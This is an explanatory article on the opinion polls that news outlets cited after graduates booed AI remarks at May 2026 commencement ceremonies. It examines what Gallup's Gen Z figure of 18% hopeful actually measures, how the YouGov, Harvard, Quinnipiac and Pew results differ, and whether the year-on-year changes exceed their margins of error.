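# Polls on young Americans' pessimism about AI, as cited after the May 2026 commencement boos

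## Which polls did coverage of the booed commencement speeches cite?

In May 2026, graduates at several US universities booed when commencement speakers brought up artificial intelligence (AI). Video of the booing spread, and journalists turned to opinion polls to explain it. Three figures recurred in the coverage: about 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, just over half have a negative view of it, and 18% of young people feel hopeful about it. These figures came from separate surveys that asked different people different questions. News reports often left out details that readers would need to judge how far the figures apply to the graduates at these ceremonies.

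### The incidents

The first incident happened on May 8 at the University of Central Florida. Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, told graduates in the arts, humanities and communication that "the rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution". The crowd murmured, then booed, and someone yelled "AI SUCKS!", as 404 Media reported in *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*.

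Scott Borchetta had much the same reception a day later at Middle Tennessee State University. Borchetta, who founded the record company Big Machine, was talking about the music business when he said, "AI is rewriting production as we sit here." When the graduates booed, he told them to deal with it, according to *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) report. The public broadcaster NPR dated the speech to May 9 in *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (Michigan Public, 2026), which fits the university's recap listing ceremonies only on May 8 and 9 (MTSU News, 2026). Few people outside the hall noticed at the time, and according to Gizmodo, the video surfaced after the later incidents had made AI booing a story.

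Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, drew the most attention. He addressed about 10,000 graduates of the University of Arizona, and the booing grew as he said that AI "will touch every profession, every classroom, every hospital". He spoke on Friday, May 15, according to the university's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026), which quotes him at length on AI but doesn't mention the boos. Axios' *The new college graduation ritual* also gives the day as Friday, and the AP reported only that he spoke "over the weekend". CBS News' *Recent commencement speeches show students are souring on AI* gives it as Sunday, possibly because CBS was working from a video that the university had posted online.

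Nobody was praising AI when the audience booed at Glendale Community College, outside Phoenix. The college was using an AI system to read out graduates' names, and on the afternoon of May 15 the system failed, leaving dozens of students to cross the stage unannounced. Phoenix New Times reported that about one hundred graduates were affected. The audience booed when the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, explained six minutes into the pause that followed, "We're using a new AI system as our reader."

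Hollingsworth and Gecker add a fifth case, at Marquette University in Milwaukee. A graduate there said she and students around her had booed Chris Duffey, who promotes AI for the software company Adobe.

### Three figures, two versions

Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cited all three figures on May 17 and named a pollster for each. Gallup had found that only 18% of people "ages 14 to 29" felt hopeful about AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll, which the polling firm YouGov runs for the magazine *The Economist*, over 70% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Axios attributed the remaining figure to "other YouGov polling", in which negative views of AI had risen from 34% three years earlier to just over 50%.

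A day later Semafor, another news site, put all three findings in one sentence, right after reporting that graduates had booed Schmidt and Caulfield. It said that 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, over 50% view it negatively, and "just 18% of young people" are hopeful about it. Semafor didn't give the young people's ages, and its only attribution was "Polls show".

The missing age range is the most misleading omission. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), the survey behind the number, included people as young as 14, and 656 of its 1,572 respondents were still in school. But "young people" reads as people of about graduating age when it comes straight after two graduation ceremonies. Without the pollsters' names, readers also can't look up the questions, and will naturally assume that all three numbers describe the same group of people. The rise from 34% and the party split are also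 missing.

Axios gave neither a date nor a poll question for the middle figure, so it was already hard to trace before Semafor shortened the citation further.

Semafor may have taken its sentence from Axios, since both cite the same three numbers and the dates allow it. But Semafor credited no one, and its writers could have gathered the numbers from the pollsters' published results.

The figures describe different groups of people. The 18% comes from the Gallup Gen Z survey, which Gallup ran with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures between February 24 and March 4, 2026. It covered people born from 1997 to 2012, hence the ages 14 to 29. The "too fast" figure comes from YouGov (2026), which interviewed 1,549 adult US citizens from May 9 to 11, 71% of whom gave that answer. The "just over half" comes from another round of YouGov polling, also of Americans in general.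 Only people in their late teens and twenties fall within all of these populations, and the two YouGov figures combine their answers with everyone else's.

Axios wrote that Caulfield "could have avoided the jeers had she checked the latest polls". That is fair enough for the 18%, since Axios had reported the Gallup survey on April 9 in *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). But YouGov didn't begin the interviews that produced the 71% until the day after she spoke.

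Axios reporter Madison Mills described the polling more loosely on the radio station WJR, saying that a YouGov poll had shown an "overwhelming majority" in every party to be unhappy about AI. She may have meant the Economist/YouGov poll, in which large majorities in both parties said AI is moving too fast. On the separate question of AI's long-term impact on society, YouGov (2026) found that 46% of Republicans were pessimistic, which is less than a majority.

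### What the other outlets cited

Most of the coverage drew on other polls. Hollingsworth and Gecker reported that about 70% of college students see AI as a threat to their job prospects, citing a 2025 poll by Harvard's Institute of Politics. This is probably the fall edition of the *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), which found 59% among all 18-to-29-year-olds. The AP's higher number covers only those in college, which suits a story about graduation. Readers of several reports will also see 70% given for a different finding, the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast.

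NPR cited Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll in which 81% of Gen Z said that AI would reduce job opportunities. Quinnipiac interviews only adults, so its Gen Z ends with people born in 2008. Gallup includes people born through 2012, so "Gen Z" in a report that cites Gallup can cover several years of high-school students whom Quinnipiac leaves out.

CBS News and Axios, in its May 19 report on the booing, both cited a Gallup poll that asked whether it was a good time to find a job locally. Among Americans aged 15 to 34, 43% said yes, compared with 64% of those aged 55 and over. Gallup suggested that worry about automation and AI might "partly" explain the gap, but that is the pollster's interpretation of answers to a question about the job market. Gallup conducted the telephone interviews between June 14 and July 16, 2025, some ten months before the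 boos, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Young Americans stand out for job market pessimism, data shows*. Gallup also noted that the pessimism was steepest among highly educated young people not yet working full-time, a group fairly close to the graduates at the ceremonies.

Axios also cited a figure from the Axios Harris Poll, which The Harris Poll (2026) describes as mainly a ranking of well-known companies' reputations. CBS News also cited its own 2025 polling and a comparison of AI experts with the public by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. The table lists the main polls behind the four outlets' reports.

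| Outlet | Pollster | Respondents | Fieldwork | Figure as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 17 | Gallup, Gen Z survey | 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 | February 24 to March 4, 2026 | 18% feel hopeful about AI |
| Hollingsworth and Gecker, AP | Gallup, Gen Z survey | As above | As above | Anger up; excitement and hopefulness down |
| Axios, May 17 | YouGov, for *The Economist* | 1,549 adult US citizens | May 9 to 11, 2026 | Over 70% think AI is advancing too quickly |
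| Axios, May 17 | YouGov, "other" polling | Americans | Not stated by Axios | Negative views up from 34% to just over 50% in three years |
| Hollingsworth and Gecker, AP | Harvard Institute of Politics | 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 | November 3 to 7, 2025 | About 70% of college students see AI as a threat to their job prospects |
| NPR, via Michigan Public | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults | March 19 to 23, 2026 | 81% of Gen Z expect fewer job opportunities |
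| Axios, May 19, and CBS News | Gallup, job market poll | 1,000 Americans aged 15 and over | June 14 to July 16, 2025 | 43% of those aged 15 to 34 call it a good time to find a job |
| Axios, May 19 | Axios Harris Poll | Americans, split by generation | Released May 19, 2026 | 42% of Gen Z expect AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them |
| CBS News | Pew Research Center | US adults and AI experts | 2025, as CBS News dated it | 23% of adults and 73% of experts expect AI to be good for work |
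| CBS News | CBS News | Americans | 2025 | 42% think AI will eliminate jobs in their field |

### How to read these polls

The pollsters in the table differ in how they found their respondents. Gallup keeps a probability panel, a standing group of people whom it recruited by random selection, mostly from lists of addresses, and nobody can volunteer for it. The Harvard poll uses a panel of the same general kind, while Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers for each poll. YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, as YouGov (2026) notes under a July wave of the Economist poll. The panel is a large pool of people who signed up to answer surveys for pay, and YouGov picks a group from it that resembles the population.

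In theory, random selection has an advantage because each person's chance of being sampled is known, at least roughly, so statisticians can calculate how far off the result is likely to be. Those chances aren't known for volunteers, who may also differ from their neighbours in ways that affect the results. For example, people who join an online panel are comfortable filling in surveys on a screen, which could skew a poll about technology. Opt-in results can still be accurate, but they depend more on the pollster's skill at correcting for who signed up.

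The correction is called weighting, and pollsters with random samples need it too, because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Suppose women make up 51% of the population but only 45% of the people who responded. The pollster then counts each woman's answer as 51/45, or about 1.13 answers, and each man's as 49/55, or about 0.89. Pollsters do this for many traits at once, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured. CBS News (2026) lists gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote as the traits used to weight a May 2026 YouGov poll. The Harvard pollsters used raking, in which a computer adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait, then the next, and keeps cycling until the sample matches on all of them.

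The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Pollsters usually state it at the 95% confidence level: if they could repeat the survey many times, about 95 out of 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally print that widest value. For the 1,572 people in the Gallup Gen Z survey, it is about 2.5 percentage points. Gallup reports 3.6 because it also accounts for weighting. When some answers count more than others, the result varies more depending on who happened to be interviewed. With a margin of 3.6 points, Gallup's sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 740 people.

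YouGov gives a margin of error of ±3.5 points for the Economist poll, so its 71% means between 67.5% and 74.5%. Because the panel is opt-in, this range assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. In any poll, the margin covers only random sampling error, and a leading or confusing question can shift the result by more than that.

Several of the figures in the coverage come from a crosstab, a table that splits a poll's answers by group. In the CBS News poll from May, 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US, and the crosstab in CBS News (2026) gives 78% for liberals and 56% for conservatives. Most statements about "young people" in a general poll, including NPR's 81%, come from crosstabs. A group's figure rests on fewer interviews than the headline number, so its margin of error is wider. Quinnipiac's ±3.3 points applies to all 1,397 adults in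 its poll and would be too narrow for Gen Z alone. Gallup's margin was ±3.6 points for its whole Gen Z sample but ±5.4 for the 656 respondents still in school.

The share of Gen Z who feel hopeful about AI fell nine percentage points, from 27% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, a drop of one third. CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI* (2026), the CBS Boston report in which a Gallup researcher spoke of a "meaningful shift", reports that the hopeful share "fell 9%". A 9% fall from 27% would have left nearly 25% of young people hopeful.

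## What does the figure of 18% hopeful measure?

The 18% is the share of Americans aged 14 to 29 in the Gallup Gen Z survey who agreed or strongly agreed that AI makes them hopeful. Respondents could also disagree or pick a neutral answer, so the other 82% did not all disagree. Gallup asked about four other emotions in the same way, and more young people reported each of them than reported hope.

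### The sample and its sponsors

Gallup ran the survey online and found all 1,572 respondents through its probability panel, which only adults can join. Of these, 877 were panel members aged 18 to 29. Gallup reached the other 695, aged 14 to 18, through panel members who had reported having a child of 18 or younger at home. This is a reasonable way to interview teenagers, because Gallup had recruited the parents at random. But it reaches only teenagers whose parents belong to the panel and, presumably, were willing to pass the survey on.

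*Frustration, Skepticism* (Walsh, 2026), an Education Week article, describes about 44% of the sample as students aged 14 to 18. Gallup reached these 695 teenagers through parents. At least 39 of them had already left school, since Gallup counts only 656 school pupils in the whole sample.

The published margin of error, ±3.6 points, is the widest case. For the hopeful share, counting the sample as 740 simple random interviews, the margin is

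$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{740}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, which puts the true figure somewhere between about 15% and 21%.

The Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures commissioned the survey, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The foundation also gives money to The 74, a nonprofit education news site, and supports the writer of *ai anxiety core*, a post about the same results in the newsletter The Up and Up. Both publications disclosed the foundation's support.

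GSV Ventures invests in education companies and has a stake in how AI fares in that field. *Envisioning PreK to Gray*, an education forecast by two of its partners, Lee and Zau, makes AI the subject of its first two themes. A 20-minute session on April 14, 2026, at the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference that carries the firm's name, also covered Gallup's findings. An investor in this field would presumably rather publish good news about AI, so the low figure for hope doesn't look like a result the sponsors wanted. The report's call for employers and educators to offer "structured, purposeful AI engagement" fits their interests better.

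### What the question asked

Respondents saw the words "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." followed by an emotion, and chose one of five answers: strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree or strongly disagree. Gallup added together the percentages who chose "strongly agree" and "agree". The table gives the result for each emotion, for all respondents and for those who use AI most and least.

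| Emotion | All respondents | Daily users | Those who never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The first column adds up to 162% because people rated each emotion separately and could agree with several. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) notes that curiosity was new to the survey in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Curiosity was the most common of the five emotions, but news reports about the booing left it out and cited hopefulness, the least common.

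The statement about hope doesn't specify what the hope is for. A student might expect AI to produce new medicines but also to make a first job harder to find, and would still have to give a single answer. The meaning of "AI" is a little vague as well. For this study Gallup defined it as generative AI, meaning tools that produce new text, images or ideas on request. The statement uses only the term "artificial intelligence", while the report's summary of key findings refers to emotions that young people feel "about using AI". Someone thinking of a chatbot that helps with homework could easily answer differently from someone thinking about what AI will do to society.

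The result is therefore best read as a general emotional reaction rather than a forecast. Respondents didn't have to say whether AI would make their own lives or the country better.

### The other 82%

Gallup's report charts all five answers for each emotion, but the report's text, Gallup's news article and the press coverage give only the combined "agree" figure. The remaining 82% includes everyone who chose the middle answer, along with those who disagreed. Readers who see only the combined figure could easily misread "18% are hopeful" as "82% have lost hope".

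Survey researchers have long argued about what that middle answer means. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith argue in *Middle alternatives revisited* that "neither agree nor disagree" can be a way of saying "I don't know". It may also attract people who lean slightly to one side but don't want to think enough to pick it. Others may choose it because they feel strongly both ways. The study *Let's not be indifferent about robots* makes this point about a 2017 European survey of more than 80,000 people. Respondents could say that their view of robots was positive or negative, but not that it was both, so an average near the middle could have come from indifference or from strong mixed feelings.

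Gallup's format avoids part of this problem, because someone with mixed feelings can agree with both "hopeful" and "anxious". Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, the report on the March 2025 wave, shows how often that happened. Gallup asked about only four emotions that year, and the answers divided Gen Z as follows:

- 26% felt excitement or hope and neither of the negative emotions.
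- 30% felt anxiety or anger and neither of the positive ones.
- 17% felt at least one positive and at least one negative emotion.
- 27% felt none of the four.

In 2025, 27% of young people agreed that AI made them hopeful, so 73% did not. Those 73% must include the 30% with only negative feelings and the 27% who reported none of the four emotions. The remaining 16% must have been excited but not hopeful. So only about two in five of the young people who didn't report hope (30 out of 73) reported anxiety or anger and nothing positive, and nearly as many reported none of the four emotions.

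The 2026 report has no such breakdown, and the shares have probably changed, since young people's feelings had grown more negative by then. But its published totals show 49% curious and 18% hopeful, so at least 31% were curious without being hopeful. Curiosity is weak approval at best, since people can be curious about something they dread, but it's hard to say these respondents had dismissed AI.

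At most 40% of young people reported feeling hopeful or excited about AI, and the share is lower if anyone felt both. At least 60% therefore reported neither, so the neutral answers can't be interpreted as evidence of a large additional group of people who are enthusiastic about AI. The negative emotions require the same caution, because 31% said AI makes them angry, but the other 69% includes people who had no feeling about it either way.

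A question that offers "both" as an answer measures mixed feelings more directly. The Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that about a third of adults under 30 told Pew they were equally both, while a majority were more concerned than excited.

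Some comments that The Up and Up collected from its young readers show such a mixture. An 18-year-old in Ohio described being "mad at myself" for using AI too much, called it "an amazing thing", and thought it should be kept out of schools. It isn't obvious how that person would have responded to the statement "Artificial intelligence makes me hopeful".

### Hope and how often people use AI

Gallup also asked, "In your daily life, how often, if at all, do you use artificial intelligence?" Of all respondents, 22% said daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly, 20% once every few months and 19% never. These shares were about the same as in 2025.

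Among daily users of AI, 38% were hopeful and 18% were angry, compared with 2% hopeful and 59% angry among those who never use it. The sample had roughly 350 daily users and 300 non-users. If weighting reduces precision as much for these groups as for the full sample, the 36-point gap in hope has a margin of error of about eight points, so chance can't explain it.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of hope among young people who use AI, but not daily. Daily users account for 0.22 × 38, or about 8.4, of the 18 percentage points of hope, and non-users for 0.19 × 2, or about 0.4. The remaining 9.2 points come from the 60% who use AI weekly or less often, so about 15% of that group were hopeful. On this estimate, daily users make up nearly half of the hopeful people in Gen Z but only about a fifth of the generation. The same calculation puts anger at about 26% in the middle group.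 Non-users, another fifth of the generation, make up more than a third of its angry members.

Even so, fewer than 40% of daily users said that AI made them hopeful, and 28% said it made them anxious.

Using AI could well make people like it, since those who try a chatbot may find it useful, or at least less alarming than they had imagined. The 2026 report leans toward this view when it calls frequency of use "the strongest predictor of positive sentiment". So does one of its main authors, the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, who told Walsh that students become less anxious and angry, and more excited and hopeful, when a trusted adult such as a teacher shows them a good way to learn with AI.

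But the same numbers would appear if feelings came first, because people who are angry about AI have good reason to avoid it and people who find it exciting have good reason to use it every day. A survey that asks about use and feelings at the same time can't show which came first. Gallup acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2025. It found that heavier users saw more benefits in AI, but left open whether they used AI more because they expected benefits or saw the benefits because they used it.

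Other differences between users and non-users could also produce part of the gap. In 2025, school pupils, men, and Asian and Black members of Gen Z used AI more than their peers, and these groups were also more likely to feel excited than anxious. Enthusiastic parents might pass on both the habit and the attitude. In the 2026 wave, pupils whose parents used AI often were much more likely to use it often themselves. Hrynowski's example has the same weakness, because a school where teachers guide students in using AI may differ from other schools in many other ways.

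Some people also use AI because they think they have to. Hrynowski described a student who feels nervous or even angry about it but recognises that it will matter for education and work. Steady use of AI is therefore poor evidence that people are content with it.

Daily users were 11 points less hopeful in 2026 than in 2025, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that using AI makes people approve of it. Hrynowski also told The 74 that the heaviest users had become "more angry", but the report found daily users' anger statistically similar to the year before.

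To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether changes in use come before changes in feeling. An experiment that randomly assigns who starts using AI would be better still. The Gallup Gen Z survey did neither, so a university or an employer can't conclude from it that getting more young people to use AI would make them more hopeful.

### How close the sample comes to the graduates

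The graduates who booed in May belong to a small part of the population that Gallup surveyed. Pupils still in school made up 42% of the people interviewed, but probably somewhat less of the weighted sample. Gallup found that 56% of pupils, 48% of everyone else and 51% of all respondents used AI at least weekly, which suggests that pupils had a little over a third of the total weight, though rounding makes this a loose estimate.

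Even without the pupils, the respondents are not a sample of graduates. The other 916 include college students in every year of study, people who never went to college, and people in their late twenties who finished their degrees long ago. The 877 adult panel members are spread over twelve ages, with an average of about 73 people at each. Only some of the 22-year-olds would have been about to graduate, too few to reveal much about graduates' views. The survey also excludes graduates over 29, who are common at community colleges such as Glendale.

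Walsh points out that Gallup didn't publish the emotion results, including the hopeful share, separately for pupils and older respondents. Older members of Gen Z seem to feel worse about AI. Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest are the angriest, and according to The Up and Up, those aged 14 to 21 are less anxious than those aged 22 and over. If hope follows the same pattern, 18% would overstate how many people of graduating age are hopeful.

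Graduates' education, on the other hand, might make them more hopeful. In 2025, 45% of Gen Z workers with a bachelor's degree used AI for work at least monthly, compared with 27% of those with only a high school diploma, and people who use AI more tend to be more hopeful about it. The survey doesn't show which influence is stronger among new graduates, so the share of them who are hopeful could be above or below 18%.

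## Was the one-year change among Gen Z a real shift?

Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, hope and excitement fell and anger rose by more than sampling error can explain. It's less certain that these changes mark a lasting trend, because Gallup has asked Gen Z about these emotions only twice.

Hrynowski told CBS News in Boston, in an interview about the booing, that "seven, eight, nine, 10-point swings over the course of one year" were a "meaningful shift" and "not just noise in the numbers". The four emotions that Gallup measured in both years changed as follows.

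| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% | −14 | ±3.8 |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | −9 | ±3.5 |
| Angry | 22% | 31% | +9 | ±3.9 |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | +1 | ±4.3 |

CBS wrote per cent instead of percentage points for excitement and anger too, which made the changes sound much smaller than they were. In relative terms, excitement fell by 39% and anger rose by 41%.

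### Could the swings be chance?

The 2025 wave was more than twice as large as the 2026 one. Gallup surveyed 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 online from March 6 to 13, 2025. Of these, 2,005 were adult members of its panel and 1,460 were teenagers it reached through their parents. The margin of error was ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.6 in 2026.

The nine-point change is larger than the 3.6-point margin of error, but that comparison isn't enough. Both waves have sampling error, so the difference between them has a wider margin than either has alone. *MoE Machine*, a set of online calculators from the polling firm Langer Research, includes one for comparing two separate samples. It allows for the design effect, which measures how much weighting adds to the uncertainty compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

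Gallup doesn't publish the design effect, but its margins include it, so anyone can work it out. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the widest margin is 98/√*n* points, which comes to 1.66 for the 2025 wave and 2.47 for 2026. The design effect is the square of the published margin divided by that figure:

$$\left(\frac{2.4}{1.66}\right)^2 \approx 2.1 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{3.6}{2.47}\right)^2 \approx 2.1$$

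Weighting therefore cost both waves about half their statistical value. The 3,465 interviews of 2025 were worth about 1,670 simple random ones, against 740 in 2026. For the hopeful share, the margin on the change is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{1670} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{740}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points, which puts the true fall somewhere between 5.5 and 12.5 points. The same sum gives the other margins in the table. If none of these feelings had changed in the population, sampling alone would produce a gap as large as any of the three big ones less than once in 100,000 pairs of surveys.

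Chance is unlikely to explain changes that are more than twice their margins of error, even when they are picked from many questions. A change of five points is easier to doubt, because about one comparison in twenty would exceed its 95% margin by luck even if opinion hadn't changed. Gallup asked enough questions that a researcher looking for the biggest changes would expect to find some like that.

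Hrynowski's rule of thumb therefore works for the full sample, where any change of more than about 4.3 points is outside the margin of error. Langer Research also warns against confusing statistical significance with practical significance, since a very large survey can detect changes too small to matter. Here the change was large, with the hopeful share falling by a third in a year.

### Why the same swing can be noise in a smaller group

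A change of seven to ten points is much weaker evidence of a real shift when it occurs in a subgroup. About 660 respondents used AI daily in the 2025 wave, and about 350 did in 2026. If weighting affects them as much as everyone else, the margin of error on a change in their hopefulness is about 9.3 points. A nine-point fall is conclusive for Gen Z as a whole but could be due to chance among daily users.

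Their hopefulness fell 11 points, from 49% to 38%, which is only just outside the margin of error. The 18-point fall in their excitement, from 62% to 44%, is much stronger evidence of a real shift.

Gallup reports that the share of school pupils who expect to need AI skills for education after high school rose from 47% to 52%, and Axios repeated the increase. The margins of error for pupils were ±3.3 points in 2025 and ±5.4 in 2026, which gives about ±6.3 on the change, so the five-point rise may be due to chance. The share who expect to know how to use AI in daily life after graduating rose 12 points, from 44% to 56%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

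Small sample sizes may also explain why Gallup's statements about frequent users don't agree. Gallup found no significant change in daily users' anger, yet wrote in its recommendations that negative sentiment "is rising even among frequent users". Anger among daily users could have risen by several points without the change being statistically significant. Hrynowski may have meant such a rise when he described them as angrier, but the survey is too small to confirm it.

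### What the margin of error leaves out

These calculations account only for chance in who took part. A change in the questionnaire or in the people it reached could also make opinion appear to shift.

Gallup added "curious" to its list of emotions in 2026. People rated each emotion separately, so the new one couldn't directly take answers away from the others, but it could have changed how people interpreted them. Someone mildly interested in AI might have agreed with "excited" in 2025 for lack of a better word, then agreed with "curious" in 2026 and no longer with "excited". If so, part of the 14-point fall in excitement comes from the change in the questionnaire. The change seems less likely to have affected hopefulness, and it's hard to see how it would have made people angrier.

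Hrynowski told Walsh that anger and anxiety were now "the most prevalent emotions". That is true only of the four emotions that Gallup measured in both years, and curiosity, the new emotion, was more common than either.

Gallup defines Gen Z by birth year, so the age range also moved, from 13–28 in 2025 to 14–29 a year later. This could have affected the results, because older members of the generation feel worse about AI. In the first wave, 53% of the adults were anxious about it, compared with 21% of those of school age, according to Gallup's press release *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025).

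Ageing could explain at most just over six points of the nine-point fall in the hopeful share, assuming that feelings changed only as people got older and that the 16 birth years are about equal in size. Under those assumptions, the two waves differ only in that the later one has no 13-year-olds and includes 29-year-olds, so the average moves by one sixteenth of the difference between those two ages. If they were 32 points apart, like the school-age and adult groups on anxiety, the shift would be two points. A shift of just over six points would require every 13-year-old to be hopeful and no 29-year-old to be.

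The share who felt anxious, though, rose only one point, from 41% to 42%. Ageing alone might have raised it by about two points, so the increase gives no sign that people of any given age had become more anxious.

Some adult panel members may have answered in both years. Answering questions about AI can make people pay more attention to the subject, which may change their later answers. But repeat respondents also make a comparison over time more precise, because a person's answers tend to be similar from one year to the next. The margins above treat the waves as separate samples, so they are probably a little too wide if many people answered in both years.

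The change doesn't seem to come from a 2026 sample that happened to contain more people who dislike technology, in some way that weighting didn't correct. Such a sample would have given more negative answers to every question, but anxiety was flat, pupils grew more confident about their AI skills, and fewer people expected AI to harm their thinking.

Both waves took place in late winter, at nearly the same point in the school year, so exams or graduation season can't explain the difference between them.

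Two waves are also too few to show whether hope has been sliding steadily since before 2025 or dropped once, perhaps after a few months of bad news, and could recover. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a guide to election polls, recommends waiting to see whether a dramatic result appears again. It also says that a series of polls moving gradually in one direction can be evidence of a trend even when each step is within the margin of error.

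Pew's longer series on AI shows a similar trend. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in June 2026. This makes it much less likely that Gallup's result was a fluke, though it can't confirm the exact size of the fall in hope. Gallup's next wave is due in 2027, according to CBS.

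### Did a change in AI use cause the fall?

Young people were not giving up AI, which could have lowered hope because frequent users are more hopeful about it. Daily users rose from 19% to 22% of Gen Z, and those who use AI at least weekly rose from 47% to 51%. Gallup describes use as statistically similar in the two years, and the increases are just within the margins of error, calculated in the same way as for the emotions.

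If anything, the small increase should have made Gen Z more hopeful. In 2025, daily users contributed 0.19 × 49, or about 9.3, of the 27 percentage points of hope. The other 17.7 came from the remaining 81% of the generation, of whom about 22% must have been hopeful. Had both groups kept those rates, the 2026 mix of users would have produced

$$0.22 \times 49\% + 0.78 \times 22\% \approx 28\%$$

instead of the 18% that Gallup found. So the whole decline happened within the groups. Hope fell by 11 points among daily users and by about nine or ten among everyone else, from roughly 22% to 12%. Excitement followed the same pattern, falling by 18 points among daily users and, on the same arithmetic, by about 14 among the rest.

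Hopefulness and excitement about AI fell even among people who use it daily, by between a fifth and a third. Among people who don't use it daily, both fell by nearly half.

The daily users of 2026 aren't all the same people as in 2025. Some may have taken up daily use reluctantly, for a class or a job, and pulled the group's average down. Suppose all the earlier daily users continued and stayed as hopeful as before, and none of the newcomers were hopeful. Newcomers would make up 3 of every 22 daily users, and hope in the group would fall from 49% to about 42% (49% × 19/22). Gallup found 38%, so newcomers could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it. The effect could be larger if many of the earlier enthusiasts stopped using AI daily and others took their place, but only a survey that followed individuals would show this.

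### Fewer expect AI to help

Young people's views of what AI is good for also worsened. The share who agreed that AI tools can help them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and the share who said the same about learning fell from 53% to 46%. Both falls exceed their margins of error of just over four points. They help in interpreting the answers about emotions, because the statements about work and learning are more specific than "Artificial intelligence makes me hopeful", and a new item about curiosity is unlikely to have affected them.

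Gallup also asked whether AI would help or hurt three mental abilities. The table combines figures from the 2025 report with later ones from Gallup's news article. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and almost all of it is people who expect AI to neither help nor hurt.

| Ability | AI will help, 2025 to 2026 | AI will hurt, 2025 to 2026 | Neither, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
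| Coming up with new ideas | 42% to 31% | 36% to 38% | 22% to 31% |
| Searching for accurate information | 43% to 37% | 38% to 39% | 19% to 24% |
| Thinking carefully about information | 22% to 25% | 49% to 42% | 29% to 33% |

The share of Gen Z expecting AI to help with new ideas and searching fell clearly, but the share expecting harm hardly changed, and more chose the neutral answer. A fair number of young people seem to have stopped believing the promises about AI without concluding that it would harm them.

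The share expecting AI to harm careful thinking, which Gallup also calls critical thinking, fell by seven points, yet Gallup's report describes concerns in this area as "not significantly different" from 2025. The published percentages don't fit that description. Even allowing for rounding, the share fell by more than six points, and the margin of error on the change is about 4.3 points. Gallup treats another seven-point fall, in the share who believe AI speeds up learning, as a real decline.

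Gallup may have been referring to the share who expect AI to help their thinking, which rose by three points, within the margin of error. Either way, there is no sign that worry about critical thinking grew between the waves, though it remains more common than worry about the other two abilities.

Among Gen Z workers, the share who think the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh its benefits rose from 37% to 48%. (The 2025 report printed the earlier figure as 36%.) Chance would not readily produce an 11-point rise, even in this smaller group. Trust in AI-assisted work changed too little for Gallup to call it a shift.

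### Why did feelings change?

Gallup asked young people how AI makes them feel but did not ask why their feelings had changed. Hrynowski has suggested several reasons in interviews, but they are a pollster's interpretation of the results.

His main explanation is jobs. He told The 74 that one of his "working theories" is that high-school seniors and college students may think AI is upending their chosen industry after they have put money and years into their education. Speaking to Axios, he linked the rise in anger to worse prospects for entry-level workers and pointed out that Gen Z's oldest members are angrier. He said someone in mid-career can play around with AI without feeling as threatened by it.

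The rise in the share of workers who see more risk than benefit fits this account. The age pattern is weaker support than it seems, because it shows who is angriest now, not whose anger grew. Gen Z adults were already far more anxious than school pupils in 2025, before hope fell. If job fears drove the change, anger should have risen most among people who are looking for work or about to, but Gallup hasn't published the changes by age. Anxiety also stayed flat, though fear of unemployment might be expected to raise it. The theory could still be right, because some people may have gone from anxious to angry while others became anxious for the first time.

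Hrynowski also thinks that distrust of social media may have carried over to AI. Many of the respondents were growing up when Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, called for warnings about social media, and Hrynowski says that Gen Z is "keenly aware of the risks of technology". The 74 also cites two jury verdicts from March 2026 that technology companies had harmed young people's mental health, but these probably came too late to affect the survey, which finished on March 4. A general wariness of technology might explain why young people distrust AI, but not why they were so much more hopeful in March 2025, when most had already spent years on social media.

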